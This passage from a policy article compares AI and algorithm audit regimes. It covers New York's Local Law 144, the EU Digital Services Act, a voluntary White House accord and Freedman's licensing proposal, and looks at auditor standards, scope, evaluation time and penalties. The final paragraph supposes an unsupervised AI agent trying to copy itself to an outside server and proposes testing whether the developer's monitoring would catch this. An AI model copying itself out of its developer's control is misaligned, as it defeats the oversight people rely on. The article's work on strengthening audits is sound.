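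The six companies that signed the accord agreed to accept outside assessment and to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. Andrew Freedman's plan for licensed verification organisations and the bill before Congress to license outside assessors are stronger, but both are still proposals.

The table puts three questions to the two laws, the accord and Freedman's proposal.

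| | Does it say what the audit must establish? | Does it set qualifications for auditors? | Does anyone check the auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (in force) | Yes: selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, with no pass mark | Only independence and impartial judgement | The city reviews some published audits, but found 1 problem where the Comptroller found at least 17 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (in force) | Compliance with the Act, but auditors have avoided setting detailed criteria | The platform must verify its auditor's capabilities | The platform does so before hiring; regulators can compare reports with other evidence |
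| White House accord (voluntary) | Only that someone will assess "safety practices" | The pledge that NPR quotes asks only for independence | The pledge names nobody |
| Freedman's proposal (not law) | Yes: that the developer meets outcome-based standards set by the government | A government licence | The government could withdraw the licence |

The accord is the vaguest of the four, although frontier AI is probably the hardest of these subjects to audit. A company can make up for this vagueness in its contracts, as OpenAI partly did with Apollo, but the accord doesn't require it to.

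### Have the newer rules learned from the older ones?

The accord avoids one of Local Law 144's mistakes because it applies to the companies that build the systems. An auditor of OpenAI can ask OpenAI directly for its training records instead of relying on an uncooperative vendor. But the accord gives the auditor no legal right to those records, so OpenAI can still refuse to hand them over.

New York's law let employers decide that their tools were outside its scope, and the accord repeats the mistake by letting the companies that signed it decide which of their safety practices an auditor will assess. A law for frontier developers could instead define its scope by something an outsider can check, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. It could then require each developer either to have every model above the threshold audited or to sign a statement that it has none.

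Employers have also sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared. To prevent this, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public website. Frontier developers would need to redact such reports more heavily, but a regulator could still make unfavourable audits harder to hide by publishing a list of completed audits, with each one's question and conclusion.

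Audits also need a rule on how much time evaluators get. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five for OpenAI's Astra model, reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then received only four. The standard did some good, because SecureBio's disclosure lets readers see how rushed the work was, but it could not require OpenAI to allow the other 16 days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

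Freedman's proposal goes furthest on checking auditors. The government would set the standards, so auditors could not adopt hollow criteria as easily as they can under the Digital Services Act, and an audit firm that certified unsafe developers could lose its licence. But taking part would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out and forgo the protection from lawsuits that certification would bring, much as New York employers could choose not to publish an audit and risk a fine.

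Scholl notes that an earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Freedman's version omits this power, so a verification organisation that finds a moderate defect can only refuse certification, and lose the client's fees, or let the defect pass. A power to fine the developer would give it a third choice.

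Lawmakers also have to decide how much detail to put into the law. New York's rule specified one calculation, and auditors could follow it exactly without learning whether women got fewer interviews. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's switch from the average score to the median partway through caused delays and extra work. The Digital Services Act left more to the auditors' judgement, which many of them declined to exercise.

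For frontier AI, a law could state the question an audit must answer and the decision that depends on the answer, and leave the tests to a standards body that can revise them every few months. For example, before a developer lets agents run unsupervised, the law might require an auditor to establish whether the developer's monitoring would detect an agent that tried to copy itself to an outside server. The standards body could set the number of staged attempts and the share the monitor must catch. It would also have to re-examine some finished audits, since New York's department approved 31 of the 32 it read.
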